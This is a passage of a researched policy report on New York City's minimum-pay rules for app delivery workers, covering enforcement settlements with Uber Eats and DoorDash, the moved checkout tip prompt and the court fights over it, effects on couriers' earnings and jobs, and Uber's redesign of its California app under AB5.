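Instacart told DCWP that its workers had no on-call time because they could scroll through a list of open orders instead of waiting for offers one at a time. Three Instacart workers who had asked for a meeting told the department that they competed for the good orders, waited 10 to 15 minutes in slow areas and drove back to busy stores without pay. They are a small, self-selected group, but other workers also complained of unpaid waiting in written comments, and one reported frequent waits of 20 to 30 minutes. DCWP decided to count this time as on-call time.

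Shipt wanted trip time to begin when workers reached the store rather than when they accepted the order, arguing that they might run errands on the way. DCWP responded that, by Shipt's own figures, workers were more than a mile from the store when they claimed over 40 percent of orders, and they started shopping in less than 30 minutes for half of all orders, which left little time for errands. Shipt already counted the drive to the store under California's pay rules.

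In 2023, Grubhub and DoorDash asked to be exempt from paying for trips that workers cancelled, arguing that workers might accept trips they didn't intend to finish or drop one for a better offer elsewhere. DCWP refused, saying that a courier might cancel after a crash or a spilled order and that companies could remove workers who abused the system.

DCWP found that Uber Eats nevertheless failed to pay the minimum for time on cancelled trips from December 2023 to September 2024. *Mayor Mamdani Announces Multimillion-Dollar Delivery Worker Wage Theft Settlement* (Khafagy, 2026) describes a settlement in which Uber agreed to pay $3.15 million to more than 48,000 workers, an average of about $65 each, and $350,000 in penalties and fees. Uber also agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 workers it had wrongly removed. DCWP had suggested removing workers as a remedy, but according to The Nation, it found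 that Uber Eats had used automated rules to remove them even when a cancellation wasn't their fault.

Uber told Streetsblog NYC (*The Mamdani Effect*, 2026) that it corrected the problem immediately after DCWP raised it in August 2024. It is unclear whether the omission was a mistake or a choice, but the rule was explicit on the point. The case also shows the limits of the city's early monitoring. In April 2024, in the middle of the period covered by the settlement, DCWP reviewed compliance data that indicated Uber and DoorDash were following the law.

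Some companies appear simply to have underpaid workers. Streetsblog NYC reports that HungryPanda ignored the minimum for the first five weeks and paid one worker $7.84 an hour when the minimum was $17.96. In January 2026 the city sued Motoclick, another delivery company, and its chief executive, accusing them of stealing millions of dollars in pay and tips, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Advocacy Remarks Delivery App Settlements*. That June, Koo (2026) reported, the city moved to bar a food delivery app from operating unless it started paying the minimum. The company's own reports showed pay as low as $1.82 an hour. These cases offer little evidence of how companies look for lawful ways to adapt.

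### The DoorDash settlement

DoorDash's case involved both payment errors and a dispute over what counted as on-call time. On September 22, 2026, the company agreed to pay $131.5 million, the largest worker settlement in the city's history. Investigators examined 152 million payments and 110 million hours of work, according to Black Enterprise's *DoorDash To Pay $131.5M After NYC Delivery Workers Were Unpaid* (2026). More than 260,000 workers are to receive about twice the amount DoorDash underpaid them.

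DoorDash said "Simply put, we screwed up" in a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *DoorDash to pay $131M for underpaying delivery workers in New York City* (2026). It called its mistakes unintentional and blamed many of them on software bugs and complicated deliveries, such as those that crossed the city limits or were canceled. That explanation is plausible for the missing payments, which averaged $7.70 per affected worker, but missed and late payments account for only $12.3 million of the $131 million settlement.

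More than $83 million of the settlement is for on-call time, and DoorDash admitted no mistake on this part. It maintained that its method had been "fair, practical and legal" and said it would follow the city's guidance rather than fight in court, according to Engadget's *DoorDash will pay $131.5 million*. Mint's *NYC Mayor Mamdani announces $131.5 million DoorDash settlement over underpaid delivery workers*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, explains that the disagreement was about couriers waiting outside the city, in New Jersey or on Long Island, who could still receive orders within it.

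The rule's wording favors the city because on-call time depends on whether a worker is available for trips with a pickup or drop-off in New York City, and the definition includes nothing about where the worker waits. But a courier in New Jersey may spend most of the day waiting for local orders, with only an occasional one from Manhattan, and the definition provides no way to divide that time. The parties settled, so no court has decided whether all of it should count.

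According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026), DoorDash must send the city detailed data every month until at least September 2029, and an internal compliance monitor must certify each year that the company is following the agreement. Two outside groups, the Workers Justice Project and the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, are building software that lets couriers record what the app shows them, which would let the city check the company's figures.

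The company also may not offer deliveries to workers unless it pays them for on-call or trip time. It can comply by paying couriers who wait across the Hudson River or by no longer showing them orders from the city. The second option would replace the disputed calculation with another limit on access.

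## New York's delivery apps and the moved tip prompt

Limiting log-ins reduced what New York's delivery apps owed couriers for waiting. In the week of December 4, 2023, when DCWP began enforcing minimum pay, Uber Eats and DoorDash also stopped asking New Yorkers for a tip at checkout and let them tip only afterward. The average tip fell by three quarters within a week. The city took more than two years to bring the checkout prompt back, and tips have only partly recovered.

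### The old and new checkout

Before the change, customers filled a basket, saw a screen with an option to tip, and then completed the order. Afterward, most went straight to payment. They could still tip once the order was complete, according to DoorDash and Uber's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), but DCWP's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut* says they had to start a separate process that was easy to miss. DoorDash and Uber kept the old checkout outside New York City, and Grubhub kept its checkout tip prompt in the city.

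The pay rule gave the companies a new reason to care about tips. Before the rule, a good tip could persuade a courier to take a job for which the platform paid little. The 2021 law behind the rule prohibits platforms from counting tips toward the minimum. Some apps asked DCWP to take tips into account because certain restaurants may pay tipped delivery workers a lower minimum wage, but the department refused in its *Delivery Worker Study* (2022). From December 2023, a $4 tip therefore did not reduce what the platform had to pay the courier, but it still added $4 to the customer's bill.

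Suppose a customer orders $30 worth of food, pays $4.50 in fees and tips $3.50, for a total of $38 before tax. The platform then raises its fees by $2.50 to cover higher courier pay, which brings the total to $40.50. If the tip drops to $1, the customer again pays $38, but $2.50 that used to go to the courier as a tip now goes to the platform, which uses it to pay the courier's minimum. The law prohibited platforms from counting tips toward minimum pay, but moving the tip prompt had a similar effect without breaking the law.

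In a passage of the 2022 study that DoorDash and Uber quote, DCWP wrote that apps could lower customers' costs through "changes to the user interface that discourage or eliminate tipping." It added that workers would still get sizeable raises if tipping disappeared. The companies later called this a suggestion, though it reads more like a forecast. Still, the city knew about the option and did not prohibit it, just as it had not prohibited limits on logging in.

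### The $554 million estimate

In the four weeks before Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tip prompt, their average tip was between $3.66 and $3.71 per delivery. In the four weeks after, it was between $0.91 and $1.01. By mid-2025 it had fallen to $0.76, while restaurant apps that still showed the prompt at checkout averaged $2.17. DCWP estimates that workers lost $554 million in tips through June 2025 and continue to lose about $5,800 each per year.

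Across all the restaurant apps, tips fell from $4.30 to $2.30 per hour in a year, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Worker Minimum Wage Shows Promise … For Some, Data Shows* (2024). The average tip per delivery fell more steeply, from about $2.85 to $1.22, because couriers were also completing 25 percent more deliveries per hour.

DCWP published its $554 million total without the calculation, but we can roughly reconstruct it. About 82 weeks passed between the start of enforcement and the end of June 2025. The loss per delivery grew from $2.73 in the first week to $2.90, for an average of perhaps $2.80. Dividing $554 million by 82 weeks and then by $2.80 gives 2.4 million deliveries a week. The whole industry grew from 2.6 million to 3.3 million deliveries a week over that period, so the two apps would have needed about four fifths of the market to reach DCWP's total.

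That is plausible, though other city figures suggest a smaller share. Just before the checkout prompt returned in January 2026, the average tip across all restaurant apps was $1.18. If tips averaged $0.76 at the two apps and $2.17 at the others, the two apps make about 70 percent of deliveries, which would put the loss closer to $475 million. This is only a rough check because the averages come from dates half a year apart, but DCWP's total is at least the right order of magnitude.

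The estimate's assumption about tipping matters more than the market share. To get close to $554 million, DCWP must have assumed that customers would have kept tipping about $3.66 if the prompt had stayed where it was. The estimate therefore counts any tips that customers withheld for other reasons, such as higher fees, as losses from the new design.

### Higher fees

Fees rose at about the same time. In the year after the change, customers tipped 64 percent less and paid about 45 percent more in fees per order, according to a Bloomberg analysis in Insurance Journal's *Doordash, Uber Fail to Stop NYC Law Requiring 10% Tip Prompt* (2026). *From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup* (2026), by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, uses DCWP's data for all restaurant apps and reports that average fees rose from $4.05 per delivery in early 2022 to $6.98 in the second quarter of 2025. The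 $2.93 increase is almost exactly what the two apps' couriers lost in tips.

The average order total rose from $37 to about $41 over the same period, and food accounted for $3.85 of the increase. So on average, customers paid about as much on top of the food as before, with more of it going to fees and less to tips.

James Parrott, who advised the city on delivery pay as well as drivers' pay, told Streetsblog NYC that higher upfront charges make customers less generous. If customers have a fixed total in mind and tip a dollar less for every extra dollar in fees, the fees alone could explain nearly the whole drop in tips. The companies raised fees and moved the tip prompt at about the same time, so the suddenness of the drop doesn't show how much each change contributed.

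The other apps are a better test of whether higher fees reduced tips. DCWP says tips held steady on the platforms that did not change their checkout. Delivery apps in general raised fees to cover the new pay, according to Restaurant Business' *NYC says DoorDash and Uber Eats cost workers $550M in tips*. If Grubhub and the smaller apps also raised fees, their customers kept tipping anyway. But DCWP did not publish those apps' fees or earlier tips, so it is hard to know how comparable they are to DoorDash and Uber Eats.

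### The companies' case

DoorDash and Uber told the court that they moved the tip prompt to avoid losing orders, because the pay rule had made delivery more expensive and Americans were tired of being asked for tips. By DoorDash's own estimate, New Yorkers placed 850,000 fewer orders in two months than they would have without the rule, or about 100,000 a week. Deliveries across the industry still grew over the next year and a half, but they might have grown faster at lower prices. Couriers also have an interest in keeping orders up.

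Tip fatigue is a weaker explanation because the companies cited national surveys but changed the checkout only in New York City, in the week the pay rule took effect. In those surveys, 90 percent of Americans said tipping culture was out of control and 77 percent said the quality of service was a major factor in what they tipped. The companies could have let customers reward good service without making the prompt hard to find, by showing an equally prominent tip screen after delivery.

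The apps also argued that couriers no longer needed tips as much. Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Apps Have Caused $550M In Pay Loss for Workers* reports that DoorDash told the press its workers averaged "closer to $30 an hour before tips" but offered no evidence. DCWP's average for all restaurant apps was $21.04. That was still far more than the apps had paid before, so couriers' hourly earnings rose, although the tips they lost when the apps moved the prompt offset part of the raise.

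City officials replied that the companies could afford both. From December 2023 through June 2025, Uber Eats and DoorDash together took in $948 million more than they paid couriers, according to court filings cited by Streetsblog NYC. The companies also had to pay for customer support, refunds, marketing and other expenses out of that money, so it isn't profit.

### Local Laws 107 and 108

Council Member Shaun Abreu introduced a bill to restore the prompt in April 2024, four months after the companies moved it. The city enacted it in August 2025 as two laws. Local Law 107 requires apps to include a tip option of at least 10 percent of the purchase price, and Local Law 108 requires them to offer tipping before or while the customer places the order, according to amNewYork's *Delivery worker wage laws beat challenges by DoorDash, Uber, Instacart*. The prompt must be conspicuous and in plain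 language. Customers must be able to enter their own amount, and they can still choose not to tip.

The laws took effect on January 26, 2026, and also cover grocery apps such as Instacart. DCWP's estimate of the loss ends seven months before that date. If the losses continued at the same weekly rate, couriers lost about another $200 million in those seven months.

DoorDash and Uber sued in December 2025, arguing that the laws violated the First Amendment by forcing them to promote the city's opinion about tipping. American courts review laws that compel speech on public issues very strictly but give governments more room to regulate commercial speech. The companies therefore argued that asking for a tip was not commercial speech. They compared the prompt to an appeal for charity, because the money goes to the courier and the customer gets nothing extra for it. If the city wanted more tipping,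 they said, it could run its own publicity campaign or raise the minimum pay.

On January 23, 2026, Judge George Daniels refused to block the laws. He found that the prompt was part of completing a purchase and therefore probably commercial speech, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Daniels Refuses to Preliminarily Enjoin City Law*. The companies had conceded that they removed the prompt partly because of their economic interests, which undercut their claim that asking for tips had nothing to do with those interests. Daniels also cited evidence that their practices had "on balance" led to lower tips, according to Reuters' *Judge rejects DoorDash, Uber bid to block New York City tipping laws*.

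The federal appeals court in Manhattan has also declined to suspend the laws. One of its judges denied a temporary injunction on January 28 (Second Circuit, 2026), and in April the court refused to block the laws during the appeal (Morse, *Uber, DoorDash Can't Pause NYC Tip Prompt Laws On Appeal*, 2026). In August the trial court dismissed five of the companies' claims but kept the compelled-speech claim (Morse, *Uber, DoorDash Lose Most Of NYC Tip Prompt Suit*, 2026). It has since paused the case to wait for the appeals court (Morse, *Gig Cos.' Suit Over NYC Tip Law Paused For 2nd Circ. Review*, 2026).

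The companies could still win. On August 5, the same appeals court unanimously struck down another New York law, which required delivery apps to give restaurants their customers' names and contact details, according to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional* (2026). Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that represents DoorDash in both cases, says the court applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law must directly advance a substantial public interest without burdening more speech than necessary. The companies say the tipping laws fail this test because a prompt affects pay only if customers respond. That argument looks weaker now that the city has data on how customers responded. The tipping laws also differ from the data-sharing law because a tip prompt doesn't disclose anyone's personal information.

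### Tips since January 2026

In the four weeks after the laws took effect, the average tip per delivery was almost double that of the four weeks before, according to DCWP's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026). The new averages cover all restaurant apps, while the department's best-known earlier ones cover only Uber Eats and DoorDash:

| Period | Apps covered | Average tip per delivery |
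|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Uber Eats and DoorDash | $3.66 |
| Mid-2025 | Uber Eats and DoorDash | $0.76 |
| Mid-2025 | Apps with a checkout prompt | $2.17 |
| Four weeks before January 26, 2026 | All restaurant apps | $1.18 |
| Four weeks after January 26, 2026 | All restaurant apps | $2.29 |

DCWP compares the $2.29 with the $3.66, although the figures cover different groups of apps. A fairer comparison needs an estimate for the two apps alone. If they handle 70 to 80 percent of deliveries and account for the whole $1.11 increase, their average tip rose by about $1.40 to $1.60, from $0.76 to between $2.15 and $2.35. Couriers would then have recovered about half of the $2.90 they had lost per delivery.

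This is also the best available evidence on the role of fees. Unless the apps cut fees that January, the increase came from the prompt. Removing the prompt therefore probably caused at least half of the original drop, or roughly $275 million of DCWP's $554 million. The rest could be due to higher fees, customers who had lost the habit of tipping, or differences between the old prompt and the new one. A comparison of eight weeks in winter can also reflect other influences, such as the weather.

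DoorDash had warned of an "immediate drop off in orders" if the laws took effect, but that drop did not happen. DCWP found no discernible effect on demand, with orders at a record 3.3 million a week. Orders had already reached that level by mid-2025, so the laws may have slowed growth.

By late July, DCWP estimated that the laws had brought couriers an additional $104 million and would bring them $184 million over a full year. The two estimates don't quite match, because $104 million in six months is a pace of more than $200 million a year. Either annual figure is about half of the $390 million that the department had projected in January.

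That projection assumed the apps would give New Yorkers the same tipping options as customers elsewhere, which the laws don't require. An app must include an option of at least 10 percent, but it may preselect a lower one. DCWP says Uber Eats and DoorDash have at times used defaults below 10 percent in the city and higher ones outside it. On an order with $30 of food, about the city's average, a customer who accepts a 5 percent default tips $1.50, compared with $3 at 10 percent.

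DCWP did not publish the exact defaults or say how many customers saw them, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall they explain. The agency calls the defaults a design trick but has not said they break the law. A low default is much milder than the earlier change, because the customer at least sees the choice before paying.

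## What happened to delivery workers' earnings and jobs in New York

After the apps limited log-ins and moved the tip prompt, New York's couriers earned far more per hour but only somewhat more in total. In the third quarter of 2024, they made $22.08 per logged-in hour, including tips, 117 percent more than a year earlier. Their combined weekly earnings rose 22 percent, from $18.6 million to $22.8 million. Both figures come from *Restaurant Delivery App Data*, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection compiles quarterly from the apps' records. Hourly earnings rose much faster than total earnings because couriers spent 78 percent less time waiting.

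In January to March 2024, the first full quarter under the rule, couriers completed 1.89 deliveries an hour, 34 percent more than in the previous quarter. About 99,000 workers logged in during an average week, down 9 percent from a year earlier, and 75,000 of them made at least one trip. App pay averaged $16.95 an hour, below the $17.96 minimum, because DCWP let the apps leave large amounts of waiting time unpaid until April 1.

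Larger cuts in access followed. In March, DoorDash changed its rules on when workers could be available, which HR Dive described as part of a shift from gig work toward regular, scheduled employment. By the second quarter, on-call time had halved again and the number of workers making trips had fallen to 60,000.

| Weekly average | Q1 2023 | Q3 2023 | Q1 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q2 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
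| App pay per hour | $5.89 | $4.96 | $16.95 | $19.67 | $19.78 | $21.04 |
| Tips per hour | $5.83 | $5.23 | $2.31 | $2.41 | $2.50 | $2.99 |
| On-call hours | 912,000 | 1,032,000 | 560,000 | 230,000 | 186,000 | 260,000 |
| Trip hours | 787,000 | 792,000 | 908,000 | 801,000 | 888,000 | about 1,040,000 |
| Deliveries per hour | 1.51 | 1.38 | 1.89 | 2.47 | 2.53 | about 2.5 |
| Workers logged in | 109,000 | 105,000 | 99,000 | 74,000 | 70,000 | 74,000 |
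| Workers with at least one trip | 78,000 | 74,000 | 75,000 | 54,000 | 60,000 | about 72,000 |
| Deliveries | 2.56 million | 2.52 million | 2.77 million | 2.54 million | 2.72 million | 3.27 million |
| Customer fees per delivery | $4.96 | $5.22 | $7.26 | $7.77 | $7.55 | $6.98 |

The last two columns are not fully comparable with the others. In the fourth quarter of 2024, DCWP began assigning each week to the quarter in which it ended, which changes some figures slightly. Most of the 2025 figures come from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which uses DCWP's data but adds a sixth app, Relay. Relay has no customer app, so including it lowers the average customer fee, and the apparent drop to $6.98 may not be real. The approximate figures for that quarter are derived from DCWP's other data, including a utilization rate of about 80 percent.

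All the hours are the apps' own figures, which the DoorDash settlement suggests understate on-call time.

### Less waiting and a little more money per delivery

Hourly earnings depend on two things:

earnings per hour = earnings per delivery × deliveries per hour

Most of the increase in couriers' hourly earnings between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024 came from making more deliveries per logged-in hour. Deliveries per hour rose 79 percent, while earnings per delivery, including tips, rose 21 percent, from about $7.40 to $8.97. If earnings per delivery had stayed at $7.40, the additional deliveries would still have raised hourly earnings to about $18.30.

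Couriers delivered no faster on average, completing 3.2 deliveries per hour of trip time in both years. The whole improvement came from shorter waits between jobs. William Medina, a courier and organizer, told Streetsblog NYC that workers had to "run around the city like crazy" to keep their accounts open. That could still be true, because trip time includes waiting at restaurants and couriers may have ridden farther.

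At the 2023 averages, a courier with ten hours of trip time a week would have been logged in for 23 hours and earned about $235. A year later, the same trip time would have taken 13 logged-in hours and paid about $285, or $50 more for ten fewer hours. The gain was worth a good deal more than $50 if the courier could use those ten hours for another job or for childcare, but not if the courier spent them trying to get back onto the app.

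### Why the city's hourly figures differ

In January 2026, DCWP reported that average pay had risen from $5.05 to $21.04 an hour. In July 2026, it reported an increase from $10.48 to $27.32 an hour. The two sets differ because the January figures exclude tips and end in June 2025, while the July figures include tips and extend into 2026.

The two sets of figures are roughly consistent. Adding $2.99 in tips to the $21.04 gives $24.03 for spring 2025. The minimum then rose, and the checkout tip prompt returned. The prompt brought couriers about $1.11 more per delivery, or $2.78 an hour at 2.5 deliveries an hour, which is most of the remaining difference between the two sets.

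Totals can also mislead when they leave out a drop in tips. In April 2024, City Hall announced that workers were earning nearly $850 million more a year (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Announces First Annual Increase In Minimum Pay Rate*, 2024). In DCWP's data for the first quarter of that year, app pay was $14.9 million a week higher than a year earlier, or about $775 million a year. But tips were $6.5 million a week lower, so workers' net gain was about $440 million a year.

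The size of the raise also depends on the starting date. The Chamber of Progress starts in the first quarter of 2022, when couriers made $13.40 an hour with tips, and finds a 79 percent increase by mid-2025. DCWP starts in the second half of 2023, which gives a larger raise because hourly earnings had fallen by then as waiting time grew. Neither group adjusts for inflation.

Every hourly figure in the table also counts time twice when a courier is logged into two apps. If a courier earns $20 in an hour while logged into both, the quarterly data record two hours at $10 each. This made couriers' earnings look lower than they were, especially before the rule, when more of them waited on two apps at once. If the overlap in 2023 was the same 17.7 percent that DCWP measured in late 2021, couriers actually earned about $12 an hour before the rule, not $10.19. If the overlap had also disappeared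 by the third quarter of 2024, the actual increase would be about 84 percent instead of 117. That correction is probably too large, since some couriers still use two apps, but even with it the raise was substantial.

### The 2022 projections and who paid

DCWP had tried to predict these effects before it adopted the rule. Its 2022 study, *A Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers in NYC*, used a model of the delivery market to project the effects on apps, customers, restaurants and workers. It made three predictions that we can now check:

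- Deliveries per hour would rise from 1.6 to 2.5. They reached 2.47 in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.53 in the fourth.
- Customers would pay $5.18 more per order on average if the apps passed on their remaining costs. Fees rose by $2.55 in the year to the third quarter of 2024.
- The number of deliveries would grow 35 percent by 2025, despite higher fees. The Chamber of Progress puts growth from the first quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025 at 30 percent.

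The first prediction was very accurate. The third was close, and the 30 percent may understate growth, because it compares a winter quarter with a spring one and New Yorkers order more in winter. Most of the increase came in 2025, when the rule had been in force for more than a year. In the third quarter of 2024, orders were only 1 percent higher than a year before. The pay rule evidently didn't prevent growth, though orders might have grown faster without it. According to HR Dive, DoorDash claimed in 2024 that its own orders had fallen short of the growth it expected.

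The prediction about customers was too high, partly because DCWP modeled a minimum of $23.82 an hour and later adopted a lower one. The apps also paid couriers some of the money they used to keep. Per delivery, they paid couriers $4.38 more in the third quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. Customers' fees covered $2.55 of that, restaurants' fees covered $0.45, and the apps covered the remaining $1.38.

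Customers also tipped $2.81 less, which more than offset their higher fees. Couriers gained a net $1.57 per delivery, mostly from the apps.

James Parrott reached a similar result for early 2025. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Have Cake, Eat It Too* (2025), the apps charged customers and restaurants a combined $13.24 per order and kept $5.36 after paying couriers. That was 40.5 percent, down from about 60 percent before the rule. The apps also cover other expenses from that money, so their profits may have fallen by a larger or smaller proportion.

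### How many people lost work

When the first quarterly data came out, Uber called the rule a "job killer" and said there were 12,000 fewer delivery workers, according to Streetsblog NYC. DCWP's report shows about 10,000 fewer than a year earlier, but the number who made at least one trip fell by only 3,000. The losses were larger after April 2024. By the third quarter, the number of workers making trips was down 20,000, or 27 percent, from a year earlier.

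Part of that decline comes from couriers who stopped using a second app. DCWP counts a courier who works for two apps in a week as two workers. In late 2021, 219,787 accounts belonged to about 122,000 people. If a courier who delivered for both Uber Eats and DoorDash now gets enough work from DoorDash alone, the count falls by one although nobody has lost a job. For this reason, DCWP warns against using its figures to measure changes in the actual number of workers. It identified individuals by matching phone numbers in 2021, but does not do this in its quarterly reports.

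The Chamber of Progress claims on its web page, of delivery workers, that the city "locked 28,000 of them out." According to the group's own summary, that number comes from Uber Eats' New York waitlist in July 2024. The waitlist is evidence that Uber Eats was turning people away, but it doesn't show that 28,000 workers lost their jobs, because some people on it may never have delivered food before and others may have been working for another app.

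The group's paper also reports that the number of workers making trips fell from 87,000 in early 2022 to about 59,000 in the third quarter of 2024. This is also a drop of 28,000, but roughly 11,000 of it happened before DCWP began enforcing the rule. By the second quarter of 2025, the number had recovered to about 72,000, compared with about 76,000 just before enforcement. The paper mentions a partial recovery but still describes outsiders "who can no longer access the market at all."

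The recovery weakens the claim of lasting job losses, but deliveries had also risen 24 percent above their level before the rule. With that many deliveries, the old system would probably have employed more people than it did in 2023. A stable headcount also doesn't show that the same people were working, since apps could have replaced part-time couriers with new full-time ones.

Parrott argues that the real problem was the apps' earlier practice of letting in far more couriers than they had work for, and that the rule gave the apps a reason to stop. In *How New York Improved Worker Earnings* (2026), his reply to the Chamber of Progress, he writes that delivery companies could manage their pool of workers better on their own but haven't done so in Seattle.

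The two sides partly agree on why earnings rose. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, calls the smaller workforce "the central mechanism" behind higher earnings per worker, and Parrott also attributes higher hourly earnings to better use of couriers' time. They disagree about whether it matters that some people can no longer log in when they like. The Chamber of Progress is right that the city's averages leave these people out. But couriers' total earnings rose by 22 percent while orders rose by 1 percent, and dividing the same work among fewer people can't explain that difference. The apps must also have paid more per delivery.

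The evidence for Parrott's side is weaker on flexibility. Streetsblog NYC reported in 2025 that average hours per worker had barely changed, and Parrott took this as a sign that the rule had not reduced flexibility. In DCWP's data, however, average weekly hours fell from 17.3 in the third quarter of 2023 to 14.0 a year later. Even a constant average would be weak evidence about flexibility, because couriers who work 15 hours a week might have a fixed schedule or choose their own hours.

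The Chamber of Progress suggests that women may have lost the most, because they are more likely than men to use gig work for flexible, extra income. That is possible, but the group relies on national and international research and gives no figures for New York's couriers.

Parrott advised the city, and the Chamber of Progress speaks for the industry, so neither is impartial. Both also compare citywide totals before and after the rule, which makes it hard to separate the rule's effects from those of changes in immigration enforcement, the rest of the job market or demand for delivery. *Delivering Higher Pay?*, a study of Seattle's pay law, has a better design. It uses trip-level records from several apps to compare people who had been delivering in Seattle with delivery workers elsewhere in Washington State. A similar study in New York could track couriers who stopped delivering through the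 apps and show whether they found other work.

### How much of the raise couriers kept

Before the rule took effect, Parrott thought customers were unlikely to tip less. In *Will NYC's New Pay Standard Deliver for Restaurant Delivery Workers?*, he added that couriers' combined pay and tips would probably rise even if tips fell. Customers did tip less, but couriers' combined pay and tips rose.

DCWP estimates that app pay rose by $1.2 billion from December 2023 through June 2025 and that moving the tip prompt cost couriers $554 million in tips. By those figures, couriers kept a little over half of the additional pay. But couriers would have received part of the $1.2 billion without the rule, because orders grew.

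Most of that growth disappears when earnings are measured per delivery. In the third quarter of 2024, couriers kept $1.57, or 36 percent, of the extra $4.38 per delivery that the apps paid them. At DCWP's latest average of $27.32 an hour and about 2.5 deliveries an hour, couriers make close to $11 per delivery, including about $2.30 in tips. App pay per delivery is about $5 higher than before the rule and tips are $1.50 lower, so couriers now keep about 70 percent of the raise.

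Couriers earned more per hour from the start. In the year to the third quarter of 2024, app pay rose by $14.71 an hour and tips fell by $2.82, so couriers kept 81 percent of the increase. The hourly figure is higher than the per-delivery figure because it includes the benefit of less waiting. It is the right measure for couriers who value the free time, but the per-delivery figure is better for those who would have stayed logged in anyway.

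The gains were also uneven. If the 20,000 workers who were gone by the third quarter of 2024 had each earned the 2023 average of about $250 a week, together they would have lost $5 million a week, while the 54,000 who remained gained about $9 million a week. The real loss was probably smaller, because part-time workers earned less than average and some of the 20,000 were duplicate accounts.

Interviews by Streetsblog NYC in 2024 fit this pattern, although reporters spoke to only a handful of workers. Shahmim Hossain, a Grubhub worker who had delivered food for five years, said he was making more money. Full-time couriers with a record of accepting orders and delivering them quickly could usually book hours. Anthony Gonzalez, who worked part time, had been trying to get full-time work for a year and said all the apps had waitlists.

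Gustavo Ajche, a roofer who helped found the delivery workers' group Los Deliveristas Unidos, told Streetsblog NYC that he could no longer open an app after his day job and start delivering. He still considered the minimum pay an improvement, because couriers had previously depended on tips for most of their income.

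## Uber's redesign of its California app under the AB5 employment law

While New York set pay and left drivers and couriers self-employed, California changed the test for who counts as an employee through a law called AB5, which took effect on January 1, 2020. Uber responded by redesigning its California app to give drivers more independence. Two courts found that the changes made no difference to the part of the test they were deciding. In November 2020 voters approved an exemption that Uber had helped sponsor, and the following spring the company took back much of the independence it had given drivers.

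### The three conditions

AB5 turned a 2018 ruling by the California Supreme Court into a statute. The ruling concerned Dynamex, a delivery company that had reclassified its drivers from employees to contractors in 2004 to save money. The law's ABC test treats anyone who works for pay as an employee unless the company proves three things, which the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2020) sets out:

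- A: The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact.
- B: The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C: The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

If a company fails to meet any one of these conditions, the worker is its employee. In the court's examples for condition B, a plumber who fixes a leak in a shop is doing work outside the shop's business, while a cake decorator who works regularly for a bakery is doing work that is part of the bakery's business.

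When California sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020, it made several allegations relevant to condition A. According to FordHarrison's *California files lawsuit against Uber and Lyft for misclassifying drivers*, the state alleged that the apps monitored drivers, controlled what information they received and set the fares, and that the companies could suspend or remove drivers. The California Attorney General's *The People's Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Restitution, and Penalties* (2020) also alleges that the companies controlled which drivers had access to which jobs.

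The main problem under condition B was how Uber made its money. It advertised rides to passengers, screened drivers, collected fares through its app and kept a share. Condition C got less attention because neither court needed to decide it. Uber's control of fares and its ban on street hails and cash payments made it hard for drivers to run their own businesses through the app. It helped Uber's case that drivers chose their own hours and could use Lyft's app at the same time.

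### What Uber changed

The first changes came on December 3, 2019, a month before the law took effect. Uber made them only in California and attributed them to driver feedback and "the passing of new laws." More followed in January. The table pairs each change with the condition it seems best suited to meet, judging by what the conditions require.

| Change | Before | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers see the estimated fare and the destination before accepting | Less information before accepting | A |
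| Declining trips no longer affects status in Uber's rewards program | A low acceptance rate could cost a driver rewards | A |
| Riders can save favorite drivers and request them for scheduled trips | No such option | C |
| Riders see a price range and pay for actual time and distance | A set price before the ride | A and B |
| Uber takes a fixed percentage of the fare and pays bonuses as discounts on that fee | A variable fee and cash bonuses | B |
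| Drivers choose a multiplier for their fares | Uber set the fare | A and C |

The December changes gave drivers more choice over which trips to take. *Keeping you in the driver's seat*, Uber's post announcing the changes, explains that drivers would see the pickup point, destination, time, distance and estimated earnings for every trip. They could then turn down a trip, such as a long drive to a quiet suburb, without losing their rewards status, though cancelling after accepting still counted against them.

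Other changes had more to do with who was selling the ride. A set price makes Uber look like a company that sells rides. With a price range and a final fare based on time and distance, Uber could say that the rider paid the driver and the driver paid Uber a fee for finding the rider. In January, in a second post titled *Keeping you in the driver's seat*, Uber said it wanted to clarify its "role as a technology platform." It set its fee at 25 percent for UberX, its standard service, and 28 percent for larger or more expensive cars.

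Uber applied the same logic to bonuses. It had previously paid drivers extra for completing a certain number of trips. Now a driver who signed up for a 50-trip target and completed 75 trips would pay a lower fee on the last 25. Uber explained the change by saying that "drivers are Uber's customers." A driver could end up with the same money either way, but a fee discount looks like something a company gives a customer, while a bonus looks like wages. The change gave drivers no obvious gain in independence, so it is some of the clearest evidence that Uber was designing for the legal test.

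In its notice to riders, Uber blamed the price ranges on "a new state law" and said riders would also lose some rewards, such as price protection on a chosen route. Uber presented these changes as a trade-off for keeping the app open to as many drivers as possible, without limiting how many could work at once. In New York, by contrast, the companies limited drivers' access to reduce the cost of the rules.

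The last change was a fare multiplier, which Uber began testing in January 2020 for trips from airports in Sacramento, Palm Springs and Santa Barbara. Drivers could raise the fare in steps of 10 percent, up to five times the base rate, and Uber matched riders with the lowest fare first, according to Michigan Public (2020). On a trip with a base fare of $20, a driver could ask for as much as $100 but would get the trip only if no cheaper driver was available. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber tests letting some drivers in California set their own fares* (2020) described the test as an effort to support Uber's argument that drivers were independent.

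### Project Luigi

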